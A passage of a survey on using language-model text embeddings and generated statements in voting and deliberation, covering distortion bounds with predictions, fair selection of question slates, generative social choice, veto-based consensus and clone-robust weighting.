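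- If the prediction is right, a voter who vetoes the predicted candidate likes the winner at least as much as the best candidate. These vetoes add nothing, and the distortion is at most $1+2\mu$.
- If it is wrong, each such voter may be farther from the winner than from the best candidate by up to the distance between the two. The pairs limit this distance to $2(1+\mu)/\mu$ times the average distance to the best candidate, and the bound works out at $1+2/\mu$.

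In the bus town with $\delta = 0.2$, the head start is 2.5 points. If the prediction is B, B wins a simultaneous veto. If it is D, the candidate with the largest total distance, B still wins because the ballots outweigh the head start. If it is C, B and C tie, and if it is A, A wins.

A slightly wrong prediction should weaken the guarantee only slightly. For the related problem of placing a facility, *Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2026) describes an error measure $\eta$, the distance between the predicted and the true best location divided by the average distance from people to the best location. In an election, each veto against the predicted candidate then adds at most the distance between the predicted and the best candidate, so the distortion is at most $1 + 2\mu + (1-\mu)\eta$. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.5$ this is 2.5, compared with 2.33 for an exact prediction. An encoder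 that picks a close paraphrase of the best statement therefore does little harm. The encoder has to pick only one candidate, so the zero point of its scale doesn't matter either.

### Other uses of a prediction

Frank and Peters allow errors in the poll that guides approval voting. If the predicted shares of first choices become correct after moving at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the votes, and each voter approves candidates until they hold a share $k < 1-\varepsilon$ of the predicted first choices, the distortion is at most

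$$\max\left(\frac{2}{k}-1,\ 1+\frac{2}{1-k-\varepsilon}\right).$$

With $k = 38.2\%$, a 10% error raises the bound from 4.236 to 4.86. Lowering $k$ to 35.3% reduces the bound to 4.66. A model could produce this poll from participants' texts, and since only the overall shares matter, its mistakes about individuals may cancel out.

*Optimal Metric Distortion for Learning-Augmented Matching on the Line* (2026) extends the use of predictions from elections to matching problems. In *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025) replace distances with utilities, which sum to 1 over the $m$ candidates for each voter. A prediction of the best candidate is then almost useless. Suppose the voters split evenly among $m-1$ favourites and all rank the same candidate $o$ second. If the rule trusts a prediction that $o$ is best, it elects $o$, who may have zero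 utility for every voter. If it elects one of the favourites, $o$'s total utility may be larger than the winner's by a factor of order $m^2$, which is no improvement on using rankings alone. With distances, the triangle inequality prevents this, because a candidate whom everyone ranks second cannot be much farther from a voter than her favourite unless the voters are far apart or far from their favourites.

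Predicting the utilities themselves does help, but a wrong prediction can greatly increase the distortion. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that the best trade-off is a distortion of order $\lambda m$ when the prediction is right and $m^3/\lambda$ when it is wrong, where the designer chooses $\lambda$ between 1 and $m$. The rule that achieves this needs only each voter's predicted utility for her favourite candidate.

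One lottery tosses a coin between the candidate with the largest predicted utility and the winner of a good ranking-based rule. Its expected total utility is at least half that of the better of the two. The same coin toss gives no guarantee with distances, because a half chance of electing a candidate a million times farther from the voters than the best one still makes the expected total distance enormous. A lottery with distances should therefore use the estimates only to choose among candidates already known from the rankings to be safe.

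## How text distances are used to choose statements

Rankings can protect a voting rule against bad distance estimates only if people have ranked something. Participants in an open consultation have often only submitted texts, so each text has to serve as its author's ballot and can also serve as a candidate.

### One text as vote and proposal

In *Aggregation over Metric Spaces*, Bulteau, Shahaf and colleagues (2018) let each participant submit one point in a metric space. The point is both a vote, because the participant presumably prefers points closer to it, and a proposal, because it can win. The aim is to make participants equal as proposers as well as voters. The motivating case is a group drafting a law together.

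A draft here is a sequence of sentences, and the distance between two drafts is the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one into the other. Adding or deleting a sentence has weight 1, and swapping two neighbouring sentences has weight $1/\ell^2$, where $\ell$ is the number of sentences in the longest draft. Reordering a whole draft therefore has less than half the weight of deleting one sentence. Suppose three participants submit the drafts AB, AC and BC. The best draft is ABC, which nobody submitted. It is one sentence away from each of the three, so its total distance is 3, while each submitted draft has a total of 4.

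A group that considers only the submitted texts can lose at most a factor of 2. Let $o$ be the best point in the whole space, and let $u$ be the participant whose text is nearest to $o$. For every other participant $v$, the triangle inequality gives $d(v,u) \le d(v,o) + d(o,u)$. Adding this up over the other $n-1$ participants gives

$$SC(u) \le SC(o) + (n-2)\,d(u,o) \le \left(2 - \frac{2}{n}\right)SC(o),$$

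because the nearest text is no farther from $o$ than the average text is. For three participants the limit is $4/3$, which the drafts above reach.

Averaging the first inequality over all participants $u$ gives the same limit for the expected cost of a text drawn at random. So in the worst case, measuring every distance and picking the best text is no better than picking one at random. Measuring distances helps in the more common case where some texts are much more central than others. The factor is also 2 for squared straight-line distances, where $o$ is the mean of the texts.

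With embeddings, there may be no sentence at $o$, because the average of two sentences' vectors may not be the vector of any sentence. If one participant wants a tram and another wants a bypass, the midpoint may be near a vague call for better transport, or not near anything a person would write. The guarantee still holds, because no real sentence can be closer to the participants overall than $o$. But participants can't vote on a vector, so the organisers must either take the nearest submitted text or have a model write a new one.

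### Choosing questions for a panel

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens discusses an issue in small groups and then puts questions to experts. The groups may submit hundreds of questions, but there is time for perhaps ten. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a slate of questions represents the people who submitted them. A participant's utility for a question is the cosine similarity between it and her own question, and her utility for a slate is her highest utility for any question on it.

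The measure is *justified representation*. A slate of $k$ questions for $n$ participants fails if there is an unchosen question and a group of at least $n/k$ participants such that the lowest utility anyone in the group gets from that question is higher than the highest utility anyone in the group gets from the slate. In the following example with five participants, the slate consists of the questions from participants 1 and 5, and participant 4's question was not chosen.

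| Participant | Similarity to closest question on the slate | Similarity to participant 4's question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.3 |

Participants 2, 3 and 4 would each do better with participant 4's question, and three of five people are enough to deserve one of the two places, so the slate is not proportionally fair in the sense used for clustering. It does satisfy justified representation, because there is no level that all three would reach with that question and none of them reaches with the slate. The level would have to be above 0.8, which participant 4 already gets from the slate, but participant 3 would get only 0.7 from the question. At a level of 0.6, the group is only participants 2 and 3, which is too small.

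The audit does this for every unchosen question. It only needs to try the levels that participants already get from the slate. For each level, it counts the participants who would rise above it. If the largest group has $c$ members, the slate's score is $ck/n$, here $2 \cdot 2/5 = 0.8$. Lower is better, and any score below 1 satisfies the requirement. A direct count takes time proportional to $mn^2$ for $m$ questions. De and colleagues reduce this to about $mn\log n$ by sorting the participants and lowering the level in a single pass, adding and removing people as it falls.

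Finding the slate with the lowest possible score is computationally hard, but it is easy to reach a score of 1 by running Greedy Capture on the embedding distances. This follows from the proof of Greedy Capture's clustering guarantee. If all members of a large enough group are within a radius $r$ of some question, at least one of them is within $r$ of the slate, so the slate cannot fail that group.

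De and colleagues audited 12 past sessions from three polls. Eight sessions came from an American poll on electoral reform and four from Meta's international forums on AI. They compared the moderators' choices with random ones, with the best slate of submitted questions that an exact search could find, and with 100 slates per session written by GPT-4o. The table gives the average scores.

| Slate | American poll (48 to 65 questions) | Meta forums (164 to 293 questions) |
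|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| Moderator's | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| GPT-4o, average slate | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Exact search | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Half of the moderators' slates failed the requirement. The worst failure was in a 2023 forum with 293 questions and 11 places, where about 60 questions were closer to one unchosen question than to any the moderator had picked. A group of 27 would have been large enough to justify a place. The average GPT-4o slate scored better than the moderator's in 10 of the 12 sessions. GPT-4o's best slates matched or beat the exact search in six sessions, all in the American poll. The model can write a question that combines several submitted ones, which the search cannot do.

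The last two rows are low partly because those slates were selected using the same measure that scores them. Moderators may have had other aims, such as variety or questions the panel could answer. The average GPT-4o slate is a fairer comparison because it was not selected by its score.

All of these scores depend on cosine similarity being a reasonable stand-in for what participants want. De and colleagues checked this on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. With each of three encoders, a random duplicate pair had a higher similarity than a random non-duplicate pair between 86.8% and 87.6% of the time. They also found that a slate optimised with one encoder scored similarly well with the others.

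Neither check measures preference. The first shows that the encoders recognise questions with the same meaning, but the audit mostly compares questions that are not duplicates. The second would give the same result if all the encoders made the same mistakes, which is likely if they all follow wording. Cosine similarity is probably a better guide for questions than for opinions, since someone who asks what ranked-choice voting costs wants an answer about costs, whichever side she is on. But one of the real questions was how people could trust a proportional system "to actually vote for the people", and a neutral question about proportional representation might not satisfy the person who wrote it. De and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't ask the participants.

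Justified representation compares one participant's similarity scores with another's, so it needs a common scale, which encoder training does little to provide. Proportional fairness needs only each participant's own ranking of the questions.

### Statements written for groups of neighbours

Sara Fish and colleagues use distances earlier in the process, to decide whose views a model should try to combine. *Generative Social Choice* aims to represent 100 people's opinions on abortion with a slate of five statements, one for every 20 people. In each of five rounds, the method looks for a statement that 20 of the remaining participants all rate highly, adds it to the slate and removes those 20.

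GPT-4o was good at writing a statement that a given group could agree on, but poor at finding such a group. Fish and colleagues therefore took 50 points at random from summaries of the participants' answers and had GPT-4o rate how much each participant agreed with each point. A participant's 50 ratings are their position. Because the positions come from ratings instead of a text encoder, each dimension has a meaning that people can understand. The process forms groups by splitting the participants into clusters of 20, and also by picking random participants together with their nearest neighbours, in groups of five or ten. GPT-4o writes a statement for each group and predicts how every remaining participant would rate it. In each round, the process selects the statement with the best predicted ratings.

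Distances only help generate candidate statements here, so a badly chosen group does little harm as long as another group yields a better statement. In a test on random sets of 80 participants, writing a statement for one group of ten neighbours gave a nearly perfect predicted rating among the statement's 20 strongest supporters about half the time. With four groups to choose from, the best statement almost always reached that rating.

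A new sample of 100 Americans then rated the five statements. Each person was matched to one statement, with 20 people per statement, and 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The average rating was 5.31 on a scale from 0 to 6. A slate that GPT-4o wrote in a single step from everyone's answers averaged 5.15, so the process improved only slightly on what the model could do alone.

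Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia extended the method in a second paper called *Generative Social Choice*, published in 2025. Their system, PROSE, works from any text a person has written and limits the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. One alternative they tested relies on distances alone. It embeds each person's text with an OpenAI encoder, clusters the vectors, and has GPT-4o write one statement per cluster.

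| Data | People | Average rating, PROSE | Average rating, clustering | Violations, PROSE | Violations, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings | 80 | 3.42 | 3.14 | 19% | 30% |
| Birth control reviews, extreme and middle ratings | 80 | 3.87 | 3.28 | 14% | 23% |
| Obesity drug reviews | 80 | 3.39 | 3.02 | 10% | 17% |
| Polis, Bowling Green | 41 | 3.54 | 2.79 | 5% | 37% |

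Ratings run from 1 to 6. The last two columns give the share of 100 alternative statements that a large enough group would have preferred to the one it got. PROSE did better on all four datasets, and the gap was largest on the Polis data, the only set that came from a deliberation. A second, slower GPT-4o predictor supplied the ratings, not participants, and its ratings correlated only weakly with those of the predictor inside PROSE. PROSE had also produced the 100 alternatives and had not chosen most of them, which probably favours it.

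PROSE and the clustering method both use embeddings to find groups, so the comparison doesn't show that embeddings are useless. PROSE also checks each statement against predicted ratings and can reassign people, while the clustering method keeps the groups the vectors produced.

### Common ground with and without a metric

To choose one statement instead of a slate, a group could take the text with the smallest total distance to the voters. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) instead extends Moulin's veto core, which doesn't use distances, to an unlimited supply of statements. The paper assumes a source of statements, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, that produces each statement with some probability. A group with a share $s$ of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of other statements to it, and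 that set has a total probability above $1 - s + \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, 30% of voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of others to it, and that set makes up more than 70% of what the source produces.

To find a statement that no group can block, the organisers draw statements from the source and then draw voters at random. Each voter in turn removes her least favourite of those left, and the last statement left wins. The number of statements needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ but does not depend on how many voters or possible statements there are. The proven number is still large, about 10,800 statements for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a 95% chance of success, and the first voter would have to pick her least favourite from all of them.

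Small samples worked well in simulations. A language model simulated 100 people with different backgrounds, writing a statement for each and ranking all the statements as each person would. Given only 20 voters and 20 statements, a veto rule picked a statement about abortion that needed an average $\varepsilon$ of 0.0008 to be safe from blocking by the full 100, compared with 0.0865 for plurality's choice. When the simulated voters were mixed, compromises written by GPT needed 0.0055, close to the veto rule's result. When all the voters were conservative, the compromises needed 0.23 and the veto rule's choice needed 0.0013. A model that writes for the general public can write a poor compromise for a particular group, even when given 20 of the group's statements.

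Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Probably Approximately Consensus*, place every statement on a line by embedding it and then reducing the number of dimensions to one. Each participant approves the statements within some interval of the line. To find the stretch with the most agreement, the method scores each statement by its approvals minus its disapprovals and finds the run of consecutive statements with the largest total. If five statements score −20, 30, −10, 40 and −60 in order along the line, the best run is the middle three, with a total of 60. This run includes a statement with more disapprovals than approvals because the statements on either side of it are popular.

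A region with many statements counts for more, which is meant to reflect how much people care about it, but a region can also fill up because a few people wrote a great deal. The tests used simulated voters designed to fit the line, and real opinions often don't fit it.

### Wording, copies and fake participants

Participants who know the rule can tailor what they write to influence the result. In the bus town, the voter at 9 gains nothing under plain distance by claiming to want 30 million, but under squared distance the claim makes her favourite, C, win. Adding up cosine distances has the same weakness in a milder form, because one person among $n$ can change the mean distance by at most $2/n$.

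A text's embedding depends on its wording as well as its stance, so a participant can also change her position in the embedding space by rephrasing the same opinion. If the encoder is public, she can try several phrasings and submit the one whose embedding is closest to the position she wants.

A group gains more if its members agree on their wording. In the forum with 293 questions and 11 places, 27 people who submit the same sentence have similarity 1 to it, so any slate that satisfies justified representation must include that sentence or one with an identical vector. If 27 people ask about the same concern in their own words, with similarities of 0.6 to the most central version, the slate only has to include a question with a similarity of at least 0.6 to one of theirs. De and colleagues' search treats every submitted question as a voter, so one person could send all 27 on a platform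 that accepted unlimited questions. This is harder in their polls, where small groups discuss and rank questions before submitting them.

Copies also affect the veto core if the statements come from the participants themselves. Suppose 100 people write one statement each and 30 of them hold one view. If the 30 add 134 near-copies of their statements, they have 164 of the 234 statements, just over 70%. They can then block every statement from the other 70 people, who no longer have enough statements to block theirs. An organiser can avoid this by drawing a random person first and then a statement that expresses that person's view.

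Voting theory has long handled copies of candidates with rules whose result doesn't change when someone adds a clone, such as Schulze's rule, which uses head-to-head results. Chooi and colleagues think this is the wrong protection here. If a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority, a clone-proof rule treats the 99 as a single candidate, so the insulting one wins if a slight majority prefers it. The property also covers only exact clones, which every voter ranks next to each other, and paraphrases rarely meet that condition.

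In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) use distances to handle near-copies. They give every item a weight so that items close together share weight. Adding a copy may change the weights near it but hardly changes the others. Nearly identical items get nearly equal weights, and moving items a little changes the weights only a little. They prove that such weights exist in Euclidean space, which covers embeddings.

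A natural but stronger requirement, that a cluster of near-copies together have exactly the weight of a single item, conflicts with equal treatment. Suppose one item is far away and three others are close together and share a weight of one half. If the three form an equilateral triangle, each gets one sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should count as one, so they get one eighth each and the third gets a quarter. The three items can be arbitrarily close together in both cases, so almost identical situations would produce very different weights.

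Berriaud and Wattenhofer developed their weights mainly for benchmarks, where several tasks may test the same skill. The weights would also suit the consensus interval, where copies of statements inflate a region. They would be wrong for participants' texts that serve as votes, because 27 citizens who hold the same view should count 27 times. The vectors look the same whether the copies come from 27 citizens or from one person with 27 accounts, so distinguishing these cases requires checking who is taking part. One person's copies can then share that person's single vote.

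### What participants have agreed to

The best argument for these procedures is that they require little from each voter. Bulteau and colleagues point out that even a complicated decision, such as the text of a law, needs only one submission from each voter. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, notes that a large platform can easily collect more ideas than participants could consider, so someone has to decide which participants judge which ideas. A distance can also be used to score a statement that nobody has voted on, including one that a model has just written.

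Distances can also show whom a summary leaves out. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examined Canada's consultation on its AI strategy, in which officials used language models, with human review, to process the responses. For two topics with about 2,500 and 2,750 respondents, the study took each person's highest cosine similarity to the six sentences in the official summary. These similarities averaged 0.51 and 0.53, compared with 0.57 and 0.58 when six randomly chosen responses replaced the summary.

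Part of that gap may be due to style, because people's responses resemble one another more than they resemble official prose. Mahajan also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% and 15.3% of respondents. Those figures mean little, because they count everyone more than one standard deviation below the average, which is about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution. The differences between clusters are more informative. The rate was 79% in a cluster critical of educational technology and 88% in one that distrusted technology and its oversight, but zero in a cluster about workforce skills. Even if the similarities are rough, differences this large are a good reason for officials to reread the responses in the first two clusters.

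Text distances have more influence when they are used to choose statements than when they are used to check them. Someone who submits a sentence has agreed to publish it, but not to the ranking of 500 other sentences that a computer derives from it. Bulteau and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking may be wrong, since two people with the same ideal point may disagree about everything else. They suggest alternating voting with discussion, so that participants can see the result and change their submissions, and keeping the status quo as an option throughout.

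Whoever trains the encoder also influences the outcome, because the training affects which texts are close, and so which participants form a group large enough to deserve a place. De and colleagues' main results, for example, use an OpenAI encoder. Boehmer and colleagues warn that language models may favour some viewpoints, that their outputs are opaque, and that participants could hide instructions to the model in their comments. Chooi and colleagues similarly say that voters must find the source of statements broadly acceptable. Grossi argues more generally that the legitimacy of a deliberation platform depends on its algorithms, and that almost nobody has studied which ones platforms should use.

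For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a final vote in which participants judge one another's statements alongside the finished slate. The organisers adopt the slate only if no participant's statement would have served a large enough group better. This vote adds back some of the effort saved by using text distances. An easier but weaker check is to show each participant the statement chosen to represent them and ask whether it does.
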